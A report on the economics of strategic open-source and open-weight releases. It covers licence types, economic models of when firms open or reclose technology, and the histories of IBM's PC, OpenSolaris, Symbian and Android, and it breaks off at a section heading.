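# What past strategic open-source releases predict about open-weight AI decisions

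## What does a firm open, and what can it take back?

A strategic open-source release is a firm's decision to publish technology that was expensive to build, because it expects the release to help it elsewhere in its business or against a rival. Software companies have done this for decades, and some artificial intelligence (AI) developers now do it too, letting anyone download models that were expensive to train. Meta was among the first large companies to do so when it released its language model LLaMA in February 2023, as Young recounts in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (2026). Meta later turned to closed models, but in October 2026 it again released a model for download, as Chen reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026).

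A company may build its product around a free database, or a laboratory may base years of research on a downloadable model, and then find that the next version has worse terms or is never released. This has long happened in software and has begun to happen in AI. Firms use the word "open" for several different things, so past cases have to be compared with care.

### Open source, source-available and open weights

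Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and change. Software is open source when it comes with that code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. The usual standard is *The Open Source Definition* (2006), a list of ten criteria from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that reviews licences. Under these criteria, a licence may not charge a royalty, exclude any person or group, or rule out any field of use, including business. A firm must also supply the code in the form a programmer would want for making changes, not a deliberately scrambled version. Redis, a database that keeps its data in a computer's memory for speed, met these criteria up to version 7.2, so a cloud company could sell access to it as a service without paying the firm behind it.

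To most of its users, source-available code looks much the same as open-source code. They can read it and often change it, but the licence forbids some uses, typically those that compete with the firm. HashiCorp, for example, released Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud computing infrastructure, under the *Business Source License* in 2023. Anyone may copy, modify and redistribute the code and use it in production, so long as they do not sell it to others in competition with HashiCorp's paid version. A bank that runs Terraform for its own purposes is unaffected, but a start-up that wants to sell hosted Terraform has to negotiate a commercial licence. This one restriction is enough to stop the licence from qualifying as open source.

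Unlike source code, which programmers write line by line, a model's weights come from training. A developer runs training code over a very large body of data to adjust a set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful output. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) puts that model's parameter count at 816 billion. A developer opens the weights by publishing them for download, usually without the training data or the full training code. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1's weights and training methods but did not disclose the data, as Smith, Patel and colleagues note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

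Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, build it into a product if the licence allows, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change its behaviour. With only the weights, they cannot repeat the original training, check the training data for the source of a suspected bias, or retrain the model without certain documents.

Outsiders can change a model substantially by fine-tuning its open weights. The Open Source Initiative's conclusion that open weights mostly limit them to "superficial fine-tuning" seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with its own *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, which acknowledge that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model. But the weights do not give outsiders the means to make the next generation of the model, and that limitation matters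 most for how long openness lasts. A programmer with the source code of Redis 7.2 has the material to write a successor, whereas a company with the weights of DeepSeek-R1 would have to assemble data, write training code and pay for computing to train a new model from scratch.

People disagree about how much more a developer must publish before a model counts as open source. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may keep data private where they cannot legally share them, as with medical records. Critics reply that the data are the nearest thing a model has to source code, because the weights encode statistical properties of the data. Smith and colleagues place models that come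 with all their training data, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, in a class above those that only meet the definition. When volunteers tried the definition out on existing models, OLMo and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed. Llama 2, from Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed.

The term "open weights" also doesn't specify a licence. According to Young, the terms of Meta's LLaMA barred commercial reuse, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, imposed fewer restrictions. Developers who publish the same components can therefore give outsiders different rights.

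### Access rights and control rights

These terms all describe access rights, meaning what outsiders may do with a technology as it now exists. A firm can grant broad access and still keep all the control rights, which are the power to decide how the technology develops and on what terms later versions are released.

In *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, Boudreau (2010) studied 21 handheld computing systems between 1990 and 2004, and treated granting access and giving up control as separate strategies. Where owners gave independent hardware firms more access, new devices appeared up to five times as fast. So access can be worth a lot to both outsiders and the owner, even when the owner keeps full control.

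Control consists of a few concrete powers. The copyright owner chooses the licence for the next release. The owner of the project's main repository decides which outside contributions to accept. The trademark owner decides who may use the name. According to Valkey's *History*, contributors who wanted to continue Redis's open code in 2024 had to call the result Valkey because the company Redis owned the old name.

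Outsiders occasionally gain some control by contract. The KDE project built its desktop environment on Qt, a graphical interface toolkit owned by the company Trolltech, and KDE's members feared lock-in. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) describes the agreements that followed. If Trolltech substantially stopped developing Qt for more than a year, a foundation could release Qt under the permissive BSD licence. Successive owners of Qt also promised to publish versions under specified open-source terms within twelve months of any proprietary release. Ordinary open-source licences contain no such promise about future versions.

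Such arrangements go against the usual trend if Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) are right in *Opening Platforms* that platforms tend over time towards central control of the technology, even where several firms share the work of serving users. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, takes a related view of AI, treating openness as a relation between the leading developers and the downstream firms that adopt their models. He is critical of the leaders' power but thinks their competition for technological leadership may bring some benefit to everyone else.

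### Why an old version stays open and the next one may not

A firm that publishes a version under the Apache License 2.0 cannot normally withdraw the permission later, and by then other people will have copies. The licence's standard text, reproduced in SPDX's public licence catalogue as *Apache License 2.0* (2004), gives every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Google's *Apache License 2.0* page, in the documentation for its Gemma models, has the same wording, so these terms can apply to weights as well as code.

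The permission does not include the right to trade under the firm's name, and a user who brings a patent suit over the work loses the patent licence that came with it. Rights under source-available terms can be much easier to lose. Under HashiCorp's licence, a user who breaks the terms for one version automatically loses the rights to all other versions too.

None of this binds the firm's next release. A licence applies to a particular work, and it does not bind the copyright owner who grants it. The Apache terms also let anyone who modifies the work put different conditions on the modified whole. Stricter open-source licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require people who pass on modified versions to keep the same terms, but the owner is still free to change them for new versions. Around 1998, Ghostscript's author moved new versions of the program, which prepares documents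 for printing and display, from the GPL to a licence that forbade commercial redistribution. An owner who has taken in other people's code under the GPL would need their consent to do this, and firms often get it in advance through a contributor agreement.

Redis (2024) announced stricter licence terms that March but said the change was "not retroactive", so anyone could keep using earlier versions under the old BSD licence indefinitely. The company promised critical security fixes for those versions only until it released version 9.0 of its free edition; later fixes would come under the new terms. After that, anyone still using the old code under the BSD licence has to find or write their own fixes.

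### Four ways of closing again

Reclosing is any step by which a firm narrows the access, rights or influence it had given outsiders. The most visible form is stricter terms for later versions, as when HashiCorp (2023) moved all future releases of its products, including Terraform, from an open-source licence to the Business Source License.

A firm can instead leave the old product's terms unchanged and close its successor, as Meta did when it followed its Llama models with ones that outsiders could not download. It can keep the core open and move valuable functions into a proprietary layer. Ghostscript's author recalled that the software's later owners reserved faster replacements for some modules for paying customers. A firm can also move development in private and share only the finished code, as Google did in 2025 with Android, its phone operating system.

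Some of these steps are harder to detect than others. People notice a new licence because it has a date and a text. A proprietary layer can grow beside an open core for years. Redis had source-available modules for about five years before it changed the terms of the database itself, and an observer who checked only the core would have missed them. A firm that moves development behind closed doors may leave the licence unchanged, but outsiders lose the chance to object to a design before it is settled and to prepare for a change before it arrives.

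A firm takes nothing back when it announces from the start that its open-source releases will be delayed, so such a delay is not a reclosing. The makers of Onivim 2, a text editor, released it under a proprietary licence and maintained an open-source version that ran eighteen months behind. HashiCorp's case is mixed. The company stopped offering new releases on open terms, but its licence makes each one open source four years after publication.

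### Measuring how long openness lasts

Cases can be compared on three facts: the time from opening to the first reclosing, the form of the reclosing, and what dependants did. Dependants are the firms, researchers and users who rely on a technology whose future versions someone else controls. The core of Redis was open for about fifteen years before later versions came under stricter terms. Some dependants responded with Valkey, a fork, meaning an independent continuation from the last openly licensed version. The Linux Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that houses open-source projects, announced Valkey eight days after the licence change. Dependants could also stay on the old version, accept the new terms, pay for a commercial licence or switch to another product, so a single case may include several responses.

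The time a project stays open before its firm recloses it is uncertain, partly because it depends on what counts as reclosing. For Redis, it falls from fifteen years to about ten if the restricted modules count as the first reclosing. Projects that have never been reclosed also complicate the estimate, because their final durations are unknown. A project that has been open for eight years has lasted at least eight, and leaving such projects out of an average would make openness look shorter-lived than it is.

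Even with good dates, how long openness lasted depends on whether we measure a version, a product line or a firm's flagship, the most capable product it offers at a given time. In the case of Ghostscript, each version that its author published under the GPL remains open under that licence. New open versions also kept appearing in the product line, because he put each release under the GPL once it was about a year old. But the newest and best Ghostscript was not open source from around 1998 until 2006, when its owners dropped the delay and began to offer each release under the GPL and a commercial licence at the same time.

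An AI developer can publish the weights of smaller models every few months but never those of its strongest model, and a count of its releases would still make it look consistently open. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which compares it only with other open models, not with any stronger model that Meta may keep for itself.

Which answer matters depends on who is asking. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment needs one version to stay available, and a saved copy of the weights under an irrevocable licence is enough for that. A company planning products around future releases has to judge whether the firm will keep releasing open weights in the same model line. Anyone estimating how far the best public weights will trail the best private models has to watch whether firms release the weights of their flagship models.

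## Why would a firm open costly technology, and when would it pay to close it?

A firm that lets anyone download a model gives up some of the money it could have charged for access and gives competitors something to build on. It can still gain overall if the release raises its profits elsewhere. That calculation can change from one generation of a technology to the next, so the reasons for opening a technology also help explain when a firm will close it.

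### The motives for opening

The best-known explanation concerns complements, which are products that are worth more when another product is cheap or plentiful, as cloud computing is when software is free. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, wrote in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditise a product is to make it cheap and available from many suppliers. Customers who save money on the complement can spend more on what the firm sells.

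Spolsky thought this explained why companies paid for open-source software. He argued that IBM was becoming a consulting company, and that cheap business software was good for its consultants. Netscape gave away its web browser to make money on servers. In *Laws of Tech*, the essayist Gwern suggests that Spolsky probably drew the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

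The strategy does not work for every firm. Cheap business software helps all consultancies, so IBM gains only if it wins a good share of the extra work. The free product also has to be a close substitute for paid ones. Spolsky noted that makers of video chips would struggle to commoditise games, because a hit like Halo doesn't really have substitutes. Similarly, an open model that is much weaker than the paid ones is not a close substitute for them.

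A release can also weaken a rival that makes its money from the technology. In a survey of motives, *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) cites Gambardella and von Hippel (2018), who point out that firms may collaborate on an open alternative to get around a supplier they depend on. These firms gain by paying less for an input, even if they don't sell more of anything.

Other firms want their technology to become the standard. In *How Open Is Open Enough?*, West (2003) described three sellers of proprietary computer platforms who combined open-source software with closed parts. Opening some of the platform encouraged people to adopt it, while the firm could still charge for the rest. In *Surrendering Control to Gain Advantage*, Alexy, West, Klapper and Reitzig (2018) argued more generally that a firm can benefit from giving up one resource if that makes the resources it keeps more valuable.

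Firms may also open a technology so that outsiders will improve it. *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2018) models the trade-off for a platform's owner, who can charge more for access if the platform is closed but attracts more outside development if it is open. Recruitment is a related motive. *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (Emery, Lim and Ye, 2024) notes that skilled employees may want to show their work in public, and that a firm can spot good programmers among its outside contributors, who already know its systems.

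Some of these motives last longer than others. A firm benefits from cheap complements for as long as it sells the product they complement. A firm that opened its technology to set a standard has less to gain once most developers have adopted it, and by then they may find it expensive to switch. Outside improvement is probably a weaker motive for opening models than for opening ordinary software, because fine-tuning an open model does none of the training for its successor, although the developer can still learn from the methods that outsiders publish.

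### A worked example

The complement argument comes down to a comparison. Let C be the extra profit that a release brings on the firm's other products, S the profit on sales it gives up, and R the harm from rivals that the release strengthens. The firm should open if

C > S + R.

Suppose a cloud company is deciding whether to spend $150 million to train a model. If it publishes the weights, more customers will rent its computers to run AI, which adds $300 million in profit. Competitors will also use the model, which costs the company $80 million. If it keeps the model closed, it can sell access at a profit of $120 million, but the cloud business gains nothing.

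The company would bring in $220 million by opening the model and $120 million by selling it, so it opens the model. Training costs $150 million either way, so that cost affects whether the company builds the model but not whether it opens it. After paying for training, the company makes $70 million if it opens the model and loses $30 million if it sells it, so it would train the model only if it planned to open it.

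Two years later, the company trains a successor, and businesses now pay far more for access to good models. The new model would earn $400 million if kept closed. If the other figures stay the same, opening it would still bring in $220 million, so the company keeps it closed. The complement strategy would still add $300 million to the cloud business, but it is less profitable than closing once the profit from selling access exceeds $220 million.

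The company could also publish the weights and sell a hosted version of the same model, as Alibaba does with some Qwen models. Suppose it would keep half of the $400 million in sales because many customers would rather not run the model themselves. Opening would then bring in $420 million, slightly more than closing, so the company would keep the model open. If it kept only $150 million of those sales, opening would bring in $370 million and the company would close the model. A modest change in how many customers go elsewhere for hosting could therefore reverse the decision.

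R can also be negative. If a release hurts a stronger competitor more than it hurts the firm, the firm may gain from it even when C is small. Outsiders rarely know any of these numbers well. They may find a firm's model revenue in its accounts, but the extra cloud or advertising profit from a free model is much harder to isolate.

### What investors think open releases are worth

Emery and colleagues used share prices to estimate the dollar value of open releases. They matched publicly traded American companies to their accounts on GitHub, the largest platform for developing open-source software, and found the dates on which 29,543 projects became public between 2015 and 2023. For each project, they compared changes in the firm's share price with those in the wider market over three days from the release date. They estimated how much of the difference came from the release and multiplied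 that by the firm's market value. If a firm released several projects on one day, they divided the value equally among them.

The average project was worth $842,849 to the firm that released it, in 2023 dollars, and the whole sample was worth nearly $25 billion. Amazon and Microsoft each accounted for almost $8 billion. The average patent from a similar period was worth $53 million.

Share prices move for many reasons, so the researchers checked whether their estimates were more than noise. Projects that later became popular on GitHub had higher estimated values at release. The researchers then gave every project a random release date in the same year and repeated this 500 times. None of the repetitions produced a relationship with popularity as large as the real one. Investors seem to notice these releases, or something that happens at the same time.

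The dollar amounts are less convincing. The method assumes every project has a positive value, on the grounds that a firm would not otherwise release it, so a project gets a positive value even if the firm's share price falls. The average firm beat the market by only 0.12% over the three days, but the method attributes an average gain of 0.27% to the release. The $25 billion estimate may therefore be too high, and the study cannot show whether some releases lost money.

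The findings on complements fit poorly with Spolsky's argument. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to score how strongly each project complemented the firm's commercial products. Projects with the highest score were worth about 17.5% less than those with the lowest, after allowing for differences such as novelty and popularity. Projects with at least half the maximum score made up 54% of the sample but only 28% of the value of an average firm's collection.

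This does not refute the complement argument, because the study has no estimate of what the same project would have earned if the firm had kept it closed. A small tool that helps customers use a cloud service may be worth little, but still more open than closed. According to the study itself, complementarity may be why firms open such projects. A typical GitHub project also costs far less than a leading AI model. The study is better evidence that public companies can profit from openness than evidence of why any one of them opened a model.

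Two other results suggest that R in the worked example is a real cost, which bears on the decision to close. Projects under licences that require people to share their modified versions were worth about 10% more than those under fully permissive ones. Firms with more market power also released more valuable projects, perhaps because fewer competitors could use them.

### A model in which customers learn

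The worked example treats the harm from rivals as a fixed number. Xu, Wang and colleagues model where that harm comes from in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026). In their account, openness makes an AI model easier to adapt, which attracts customers, but it also lets those customers switch more easily to a competitor later.

The model has an incumbent developer, an entrant that arrives later with a competing model, and a deployer, which is a company that adapts a developer's model into a product for its users. A firm that builds a coding assistant on someone else's model is a deployer. There are two periods:

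1. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee for each unit of use, and how open to be. The deployer decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and people use the product.
2. The entrant offers its own model at the low fee. The deployer compares the two, picks one and adapts it.

Openness here means anything that makes adaptation cheaper, including documentation and tools as well as downloadable weights. Call its level in the first period η₁, running from zero to some maximum. Let θ be what the deployer earns per unit of use, w₁ the incumbent's fee, c the difficulty of adaptation and Q₁ the deployer's effort, which also determines how much people use the product. Adaptation costs cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), and the deployer does best by choosing

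Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/(2c).

A lower fee or greater openness therefore leads to more adaptation and more use.

Use teaches the deployer about the incumbent's model, such as where it fails and how to test it. Let k be the strength of this learning. If the deployer stays with the incumbent in the second period, its experience divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + kQ₁. If it switches, the experience is worthless, but the tools and information that the incumbent made public divide the cost by 1 + η₁. Both developers charge the low fee and choose full openness in the second period, because the game then ends and they have no later competition to fear. The deployer stays if

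kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

In words, what it has learned about the incumbent's model must be worth at least as much as the public material that would help it switch. Substituting for Q₁ gives the highest level of openness at which the incumbent can keep its customer:

η₁ ≤ k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)].

This ceiling rises as learning gets stronger. It is also higher when the fee is low, because a cheaper model gets more use and the deployer learns more. The incumbent is left with three strategies worth considering:

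- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open fully, and lose the deployer in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but hold openness down to the ceiling so that the deployer stays.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee and open up to the higher ceiling that comes with it. The deployer stays.

The table shows the incumbent's total profit from each strategy at three strengths of learning. The profits are calculated with Xu and colleagues' formulas, using one of their illustrative sets of numbers (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, maximum openness of 1.5).

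| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 1.41 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by being almost completely closed, which would reduce early use too much. It therefore opens fully and earns what it can now. Once the strength of learning reaches about 0.19, future business becomes worth protecting, and the incumbent cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.32. Openness then rises slowly as stronger learning ties the deployer more closely to the model. At about 0.24, the incumbent does better by cutting its fee. This increases use and learning so much that it can keep the deployer while being far more open, and openness jumps from 0.42 to 1.14.

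This fall and rise in openness compares markets with weaker and stronger learning, rather than tracing one firm over time. Within a single market in the model, the incumbent is at least as open in the second period as in the first, partly because it cannot take back what it has published. One firm's openness would fall and then rise over time only if learning grew stronger from one generation of its AI models to the next.

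#### Why compulsory openness can do harm

If a government requires full openness from the start, the incumbent can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee in the hope of future business. It switches to Harvest and raises its price. If it would otherwise have chosen Dominate, the deployer now has a more open model that costs more to use, and may adapt it less. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss outweighs the later gain from a rival that is easier to adapt.

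When k is 0.26, compulsory openness cuts the deployer's first-period effort from 5.4 to 3.1 and raises its second-period effort from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, the sum of user benefits and all three firms' profits, falls by about 3%.

In this example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range the model covers. Under Defend, the fee is already high, so compulsory openness brings its benefits without raising the price. When k is 0.20, it more than doubles welfare. The model shows that a rule requiring openness can backfire by raising prices, but this example gives little reason to expect that in most cases. The numbers also exclude safety, which may be a government's main concern.

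### A model in which the firm's lead and size decide

In Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a firm has its own applications that benefit from a better language model, and it owns a share m of all the applications that could use one. Its model has quality q, and a free open model that is no better already exists. In each period, the firm can open its model permanently or keep it closed for another period and sell access.

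If it opens, everyone uses its model, and outside users help to improve it. Quality in the next period is

q + ψI + φE,

where I is the computing power that the firm's own applications use, E is what everyone else uses, and ψ and φ measure how well each turns into improvements. If the firm stays closed, it earns money from outside customers but loses the φE. Anyone who finds the access fee too high uses the free model instead and helps to improve that. This gives the firm a reason to charge less than the price that would earn it the most today, since a high price speeds up its free competitor.

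The firm opens if its lead over the free model is small, because it can't charge much for access and so gives up little by opening. It stays closed if the lead is large, because outsiders will pay well for access and the free alternative is less of a threat. Habibi proves that if the firm is indifferent at some quality q*, it opens below q* and closes above it.

A firm's willingness to open its technology rises and then falls as its share of applications grows, in an inverted U. A firm with very few applications gains little from a better model and would rather sell access. A firm with a moderate share gains a lot from faster improvement, and there are still enough outsiders to provide it. If a firm owns nearly all the applications, outsiders can add little to what it does itself. There is no formula for this result, which comes from solving the economic model numerically with parameters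 that Habibi says readers should not take literally.

The same calculations suggest that a firm with a small lead benefits from a strong open community, because it expects to open its own model, while a firm with a large lead would want open development to be less productive. The open community is then its competitor, and it would gain from regulation that slows that community down. A leading developer's warnings about open models may therefore coincide with its commercial interests, though that does not make them insincere.

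Habibi also looked at 86 models with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test marked out of 100. A model's chance of open release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower when its lead over the best open model was ten points larger. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to be open than those from other for-profit developers. The first result fits the theory well. The second supports the inverted U less strongly, because it rests on three large companies and Google's small open models count the same as a flagship in the data.

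The theory also depends on outsiders doing useful work on an open model. To test this, Habibi compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 programmers on projects outside AI, before and after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the method. But interest in language models was growing quickly at the time, and the researchers were already becoming more active before the release. The group also seems to include people whose first papers on language models came out later that year, and who would have become busier anyway. LLaMA probably did stimulate research, but these figures don't establish by how much, or whether Meta's own models got better as a result, which is what matters for its decision.

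### What each model predicts, and what would break it

The two models agree that a firm may open for profit, but they point to different things to watch.

| What an observer could check | Xu and colleagues | Habibi |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's model pulls further ahead of open ones | No prediction, since all models are equally capable | The firm is more likely to close |
| Customers' experience becomes more specific to one model | Openness falls, then rises | No effect |
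| The firm owns more of the applications that use its model | A developer that fully owns its deployer opens completely | Openness rises, then falls |
| Price of access | Among firms that keep their customers, a low fee goes with more openness | A closed firm charges less than would earn it the most today |
| Customers after a full release | They move to a rival's model | They use the firm's model and help to improve it |

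The sharpest disagreement is in the last row. The release does not look like Harvest if customers of a newly opened model stay with that developer's models for years. But if they soon leave for a competitor, the developer gets few of the improvements that Habibi counts on.

Xu and colleagues tested how much their results depend on their assumptions, and some of the results are fragile. In their main analysis, they assume that what a deployer learns about the incumbent's AI model doesn't help it use another one. If some learning does transfer, then with the numbers used above, Dominate disappears when that learning has a strength of just 0.018, compared with up to 0.267 for learning about the incumbent's own model. The openness trap disappears at about 0.005. Much of what a company learns from building an AI product, such as how to collect good test cases, seems useful with any model, so the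 trap looks like the least secure of their results.

If published material helps a deployer adapt the entrant's model less than two-thirds as much as the main model assumes, the trap disappears, and below about two-ninths the incumbent has no reason to restrict openness at all. When entry is costly, the incumbent may instead choose a strategy called Exclude, in which it publishes just little enough to keep the entrant out, then charges the high fee in the second period. In the paper's example, compulsory openness raises welfare in every case where the incumbent would otherwise choose Exclude.

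A more basic limit is that the deployer in this model always pays a developer for access. A customer can run open weights on its own computers or through another hosting company, and the original developer may then earn nothing even if the customer never switches models. The theory therefore fits Alibaba's paid service better than it fits a developer that publishes weights and leaves the hosting to others. It also assumes that deployers don't plan ahead, but one that saw the risk of lock-in might spread its work across several models from the start.

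Habibi's results depend most on φ, the value of outside work. If φ is small enough, as it may well be for open weights, the firm never opens, even with a tiny lead. Also, only one firm makes a choice in Habibi's model. Real developers watch each other, and one with a large lead might release its weights to hurt a competitor that depends on selling access. Finally, a firm that opens in Habibi's model earns nothing from hosting, although in the worked example hosting income can be enough to keep an AI model open.

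Neither theory includes a firm that opens one model and withholds its successor, which is the form of reclosing that matters most for open weights. Habibi's comes closer, because the same rule can apply to each new generation. A developer that trails the leaders has little to lose by publishing a model that is only slightly better than the free ones. Under the rule, it should close its next model if that model is far better than the free ones, then open again if open competitors catch up. An observer can check this by comparing each new model with the best open one available at its release.

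## How did incumbents tighten platforms they had opened?

IBM, Sun Microsystems, Nokia and Google each opened a platform, a technology on which other companies build products. All four platforms later became less open. Google has kept its hold over most phone makers outside China, but closing did little to help IBM, Nokia or Oracle, which had bought Sun. Whether outsiders had an alternative seems to have mattered more than how much each firm closed.

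### IBM and the PC

IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981. A small team had designed it in about a year, mostly from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Developing it therefore probably cost little by IBM's standards. IBM published a manual with the circuit diagrams and the code of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and connects software to the hardware. Apple and others already sold personal computers, and IBM wanted outside firms to supply expansion cards and programs quickly.

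Anyone could read the BIOS code, but it was not open source. IBM kept the copyright, which should have stopped rivals from copying it. Compaq got around the copyright by having one group of engineers describe what the BIOS did and another group, who had never seen the code, write a new program from the description. It announced a compatible computer in November 1982. From 1984, Phoenix Technologies sold a compatible BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one, and Intel and Microsoft were free to sell those manufacturers the other important parts.

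IBM tried to recover control of the PC in April 1987, five years and eight months after launching it. Its new PS/2 computers connected expansion cards to the rest of the machine through a proprietary bus called Micro Channel. Existing cards did not fit, and rivals had to pay IBM for a licence to build compatible machines. In September 1988, Compaq and eight other manufacturers announced a competing bus, EISA, that accepted the old cards. Few rivals adopted Micro Channel, and IBM moved to other designs in the 1990s.

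Lost profit was probably the main trigger. Huang, Parker and colleagues, in *Altruism or Shrewd Business* (2020), name the open architecture as one of the main reasons IBM eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo, since any manufacturer could make a compatible machine. In their model of two competing firms, openness hurts the open firm if its competitor can learn the technology cheaply. If learning is expensive, openness can help, because the competitor sees how good the technology is and spends less trying to beat it. On this view, IBM's position got worse once Phoenix sold a ready-made BIOS, because a new competitor no longer had to work out how to write one.

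IBM also had a technical reason to replace the old bus in the PS/2, even without imitators, because it was too slow for newer processors. That explains the new design but not the licence terms. The imitators' machines were also cheaper, and might have kept taking IBM's customers whatever bus IBM used.

### Sun, Oracle and OpenSolaris

Sun made servers and the Solaris operating system that ran on them. It said Solaris 10 had cost about $500 million to develop. In June 2005 it published most of the source code under an open-source licence as OpenSolaris. Sun earned its money mainly from hardware and support, and many programmers were choosing Linux, a free operating system that ran well on cheaper machines. A free Solaris might win some of them back and help Sun sell more servers.

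Oracle completed its purchase of Sun in January 2010. That August, five years and two months after OpenSolaris was opened, Oracle said in an internal memo, which leaked, that it would stop publishing the code as its engineers wrote it and would issue no more OpenSolaris versions. It planned to release the open-source parts only after each full commercial version. When Solaris 11 came out in November 2011, Oracle did not publish the source code of the kernel, the core of the system. Some OpenSolaris programmers had already started illumos, a fork of the open code.

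The change of owner looks like the trigger, since Oracle acted within seven months. The memo's reasons were a shortage of engineers and a wish to release new features in Oracle's own product first. But Sun might have closed the project itself if it had stayed independent, since it had been losing a lot of money and OpenSolaris had not stopped customers from moving to Linux.

Closing the source code did not revive Solaris. Oracle kept selling support to existing customers, for whom moving was expensive, but it cut much of the Solaris staff in 2017. Linux was already beating Solaris before Oracle closed the code in 2010, so Solaris's decline is weak evidence that closing it was a mistake.

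### Nokia and Symbian

Symbian was the operating system on most of Nokia's smartphones. In 2008, Nokia agreed to pay about €264 million for the roughly half of Symbian's developer that it did not already own. It then gave the software to a new nonprofit, the Symbian Foundation, which published the full source code in February 2010. Apple's iPhone and Google's Android were taking customers, and Nokia, which made its money from phones, hoped that other manufacturers would share the cost of a free system and that programmers would write more apps for it.

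Symbian's opening was the shortest of the four. Samsung and Sony Ericsson dropped Symbian in autumn 2010. In November, the Symbian Foundation announced that Nokia would take over development, and the foundation's public websites closed in December, ten months after the release. Nokia put the code on its own site for selected partners in spring 2011, and that April it said Symbian was no longer an open-source project. By then, Nokia had chosen Microsoft's Windows Phone for its future smartphones. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014.

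Nokia closed Symbian because the opening had failed to attract other manufacturers. Samsung and Sony Ericsson had their own reasons to leave. Symbian dated from a time of small screens and keypads, and many programmers found it hard to write touchscreen apps for it. Ten months was also too short to show whether outside programmers could have fixed that. Stephen Elop, who had joined Nokia from Microsoft as chief executive in September 2010, may still have hastened the end, and some observers would give his role more weight.

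### Google and Android

In 2005, Google bought the company that had started Android. It paid over $50 million, according to Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, and must have spent far more on developing Android since. Google published the source code in October 2008 under the Apache License 2.0. The aim was to protect its search business, as the European Commission set out in *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018). Google got most of its revenue through its search engine, which people might stop using when they moved from desktop computers to phones. A free operating system on many phones complemented search advertising.

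Android's open code covers the basic functions of a phone. Google kept its own apps closed, including the Play Store, which accounted for more than 90% of Android app downloads. A phone maker that wanted the Play Store had to sign a contract with Google and install Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. It also had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.

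The Apache licence allowed manufacturers to sell phones with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android. But a manufacturer that tried this with even one phone would have broken its contract with Google and risked losing the Play Store on all its other phones. The Commission found evidence that Google's conduct had prevented several large manufacturers from developing and selling Fire OS devices.

Google also moved functions that apps rely on out of the open code. *Android and Users' Freedom*, a page by GNU Project campaigners with a strong view of what counts as free software, describes how many basic facilities went into Google Play Services, a proprietary library. An app that needs this library can't run on a fully free version of Android, even if the app's own code is free. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), the Commission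 found that the contracts restricted competition more because fork developers could not use Google's proprietary programming interfaces, through which apps call system functions.

*Exploiting and defending open digital platforms with boundary resources* (Karhu, Gustafsson and Lyytinen, 2018) studied five Android forks and concluded more generally that platform owners use programming interfaces, agreements and similar tools to fight forks as well as to work with outsiders. Most researchers had previously treated these tools as means of cooperation.

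#### When did Google first reclose Android?

The European Commission dated Google's illegal restrictions on Android forks from 2011 because it judged that Google became dominant in Android app stores that year, so the date does not show when Google first wrote the terms. If the restrictions were there from the start, Google never gave phone makers the freedom that the licence seemed to promise, and so could not have taken it away later.

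The clearest early example came in March 2011, about two years and five months after Android's first release. Google withheld the source code of Honeycomb, its version of Android for tablets, "for the foreseeable future" (Los Angeles Times, *Google delays delivering Android Honeycomb for open source*, 2011). Andy Rubin, who ran Android, said his team had taken a "shortcut" to ship the tablet on schedule and had not considered what it would take to run the software on phones (eWeek, *Google delays Honeycomb delivery to open source*). Google wanted tablets on sale before Apple's iPad 2. In April, Rubin called the delay temporary and denied any change of strategy (Los Angeles Times, *Google defends its openness for Android*, 2011).

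Google published the next version's code that November, which supports Rubin's account. Google was also still trying to catch Apple in tablets, so dominance doesn't explain why it withheld Honeycomb's code, though it may explain the contracts.

#### The fines and what replaced the contracts

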